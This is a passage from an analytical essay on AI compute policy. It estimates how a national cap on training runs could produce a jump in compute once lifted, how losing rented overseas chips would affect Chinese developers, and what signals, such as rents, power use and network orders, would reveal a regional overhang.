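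The result is sensitive to how many chips companies buy. At Belrose's rate of improvement, better chips account for less than a doubling over two years, and higher spending accounts for the remaining fivefold growth. If the stock doubled each year instead of tripling, the jump without displacement would be fourfold.

The government could end the cap gradually, for example in four equal steps over a year. The largest domestic training run could then grow by a factor of 1.7 each quarter, but that is still ninefold growth over the year, compared with the normal threefold. Al Ramiah and colleagues would limit chip production as well as training, which would address the cause of the overhang. The United States is the only country that could come close to doing that alone.

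### China with and without its rented chips

China's position is different because its developers are short of compute and have little reason to leave a stockpile idle. They have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home and rent 1.0 million abroad, according to ChinaTalk's median figures. Losing every rental would cut their total by 36 percent, or by 25 to 50 percent across ChinaTalk's range for rentals, with the domestic figure unchanged.

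The length of the setback depends on how fast they can replace the chips. If China's stock were tripling every year, the loss would equal about five months of growth. If it were doubling, the loss would equal seven to eight months. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would nominally replace nearly all of the lost chips.

Training could suffer more than it appears from the total, because the domestic figure includes the weakened H20s and the smuggled chips that Nvidia won't service. Without these, the rented chips make up nearly half of what remains. Chinese firms could use the H20s to serve customers and free better chips for training, but they have probably done a lot of this already.

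The largest single cluster would shrink even more. The cluster ByteDance shares with Oracle in Johor may have five times the compute of its possible campus in Inner Mongolia. If so, losing the Johor cluster would cut the company's largest possible training run at one site by about four-fifths.

The rented chips would stay in place. If American or Malaysian customers took them over, no overhang would form, and Malaysia's share of the world's training might even rise. If they sat idle, Malaysia would have a regional overhang, and Washington would largely decide through its licenses who could use it. If Washington then suspended the November rule in a trade deal, Chinese developers could go from 1.8 million back to 2.8 million, a jump of 56 percent. That equals three or four months of the usual growth in training runs, far less than the jump after a two-year cap in a region that kept buying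 chips.

### Reasons to expect a smaller jump

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause followed by a rapid return to the old trend, and found no good examples. The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and serious progress resumed only in 1963, when drivers began using jet engines that manufacturers had developed for aircraft. Records then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before another pause.

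Heninger suggests several reasons why such catch-up is rare. Governments seldom remove a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences stopped all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and when the ban ended a year later, strict guidelines replaced it. A ban also drives away investors and students. When an industry stops growing, its suppliers have less reason to improve what they sell to it.

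These reasons apply less well to a cap in one country. Investors and engineers can move to an uncapped country instead of leaving the field, and Nvidia can keep selling chips there. Foreign competition also gives the government a reason to drop its cap. Heninger's evidence is therefore more reassuring about a worldwide pause than a national one, though it doesn't show that national pauses cause jumps. A reply on the LessWrong version of Heninger's post mentions a possible regional case, the US Navy between the world wars, which may have caught up after pausing while other great powers' navies did not. But a navy's tonnage depends mostly on how threatened its government feels, so the comparison with AI is loose.

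*Against argument from overhang risk* also argues that a pause would reduce spending on chips, research and infrastructure, so developers would be slow to catch up. A commenter objects that if the pause covered only the largest runs, about 90 percent of the overhang problem would remain, because demand for running existing models would sustain chip sales. The objection seems right for a cap on large runs, since much compute already goes to other things.

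Another commenter estimated that a three-year pause would lead to a 32,000-fold jump, which is much too high. The commenter assumed that a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute after three years. At Epoch AI's figure of about 30 percent better value per year, it would buy only 2.2 times as much.

Developers also need practice with large training runs. Stein-Perlman argues that a 10^28 FLOP run would go better if the same people had completed a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. Companies that had obeyed a cap for two years would probably work up to a ninefold increase in compute over two or three runs, each taking months. If catching up takes as long as ordinary progress would have, the danger largely disappears, because safety researchers get just as much time with each new generation of models.

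Training abroad weakens that protection, because a company that has trained larger models in Malaysia comes home with experienced staff and tested software. In the model, moving 10 percent of new chips abroad reduces the jump at home from a factor of 9.0 to 8.2, but it may make the remaining jump much easier to carry out. A government that fears a sudden jump is safest with either no training abroad or a great deal of it.

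Chip age matters less when the stock is growing quickly. Two-year-old chips cost more to run than new ones for the same work, and some have failed, but in a stock that triples every year, eight-ninths of the chips are less than two years old. Age would matter much more after a ten-year cap or if companies stopped buying chips.

Poor links between chips are a bigger problem when a host's machines were set up to run models rather than train them. A finished model can often fit on one rack, so an operator may not have paid for fast connections between racks. Adding them later requires new equipment and time offline. Such a cluster would be poorly suited to pretraining a frontier model, so counting all of a host's chips as spare training capacity overstates the overhang.

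### The gap between Chinese and American models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Since 2023, every model at its frontier has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

That gap is smaller than the compute figures would suggest. By Epoch AI's estimate of national shares, the United States has roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, eight times what China has at home. If training runs grow four to five times a year and developers on both sides use similar shares of their countries' chips, a developer with an eighth of the compute should be almost 17 months behind. Counting the rented chips reduces the expected lag to 13 months. Chinese developers must be making up the rest in other ways, such as distillation, published research and more efficient training.

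By the same reasoning, losing the rented chips would add three or four months to the lag. A lag of ten or eleven months would still be within the range since 2023, so nobody could confidently attribute it to the loss of the chips. If the size of the largest cluster matters more than the total, a fivefold cut would add about 13 months and bring the lag to 20 months, which would be hard to miss.

Other measures put the two countries closer together. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a 2.7 percent difference between their best models. That percentage is hard to convert into months, and when both models do well on a test, their scores can't differ much. Epoch AI reports that on its index, the best models with published weights, several of them Chinese, have been four months and 8 points behind closed models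 since January 2026. At the average pace Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The frontier has therefore probably been moving faster than that average, and a gap that looks stable in months can be growing in capability.

Kimi K3 shows how much depends on the choice of tests and rival. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

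The effect of a sudden supply of chips on China depends on why the gap between Chinese and American models is small. If Chinese developers have methods that get more out of each chip, they could apply them on a larger scale and might move ahead. If they are close mainly because they copy American models, extra chips would help them catch up faster but wouldn't by themselves take them past the leader.

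### What would reveal a regional overhang

The most direct measure of a regional overhang would compare the largest training run in a region with how much computation its chips could do. In the model, the region's chips could do ten times the computation of the largest run within 90 days when the cap begins and, if none of the new chips go abroad, 90 times when it ends. Customs data can give a rough count of the chips. The size of the largest run is harder to find because developers often keep it secret, but a government with a cap could require them to report it.

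Rental prices help distinguish idle chips from busy ones. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year, so few chips were probably idle worldwide. If one country had an overhang of idle chips, rents would fall there but not in the rest of the world. If a host country's chips are busy running models, rents will stay high whether or not those chips could be switched to training.

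Electricity use could reveal a data center's switch from serving users to training models. A center that serves users in nearby time zones should draw less power at night, while a training run keeps demand high around the clock. If a large campus moved from the first pattern to the second, that would be a reason to ask the operator why. An order for fast network equipment at a site that had only run finished models would also be a reason to ask. Neither would prove that training had begun, since an operator can fill quiet hours with other work or upgrade its network for ordinary reasons.

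Whether unused chips were an overhang depends on how soon after a cap ends developers complete a training run several times larger than the old limit. If they do it within six months, the chips were an overhang. If it takes them a year and a half, they have gained little on the normal pace, no matter how many unused chips they had.
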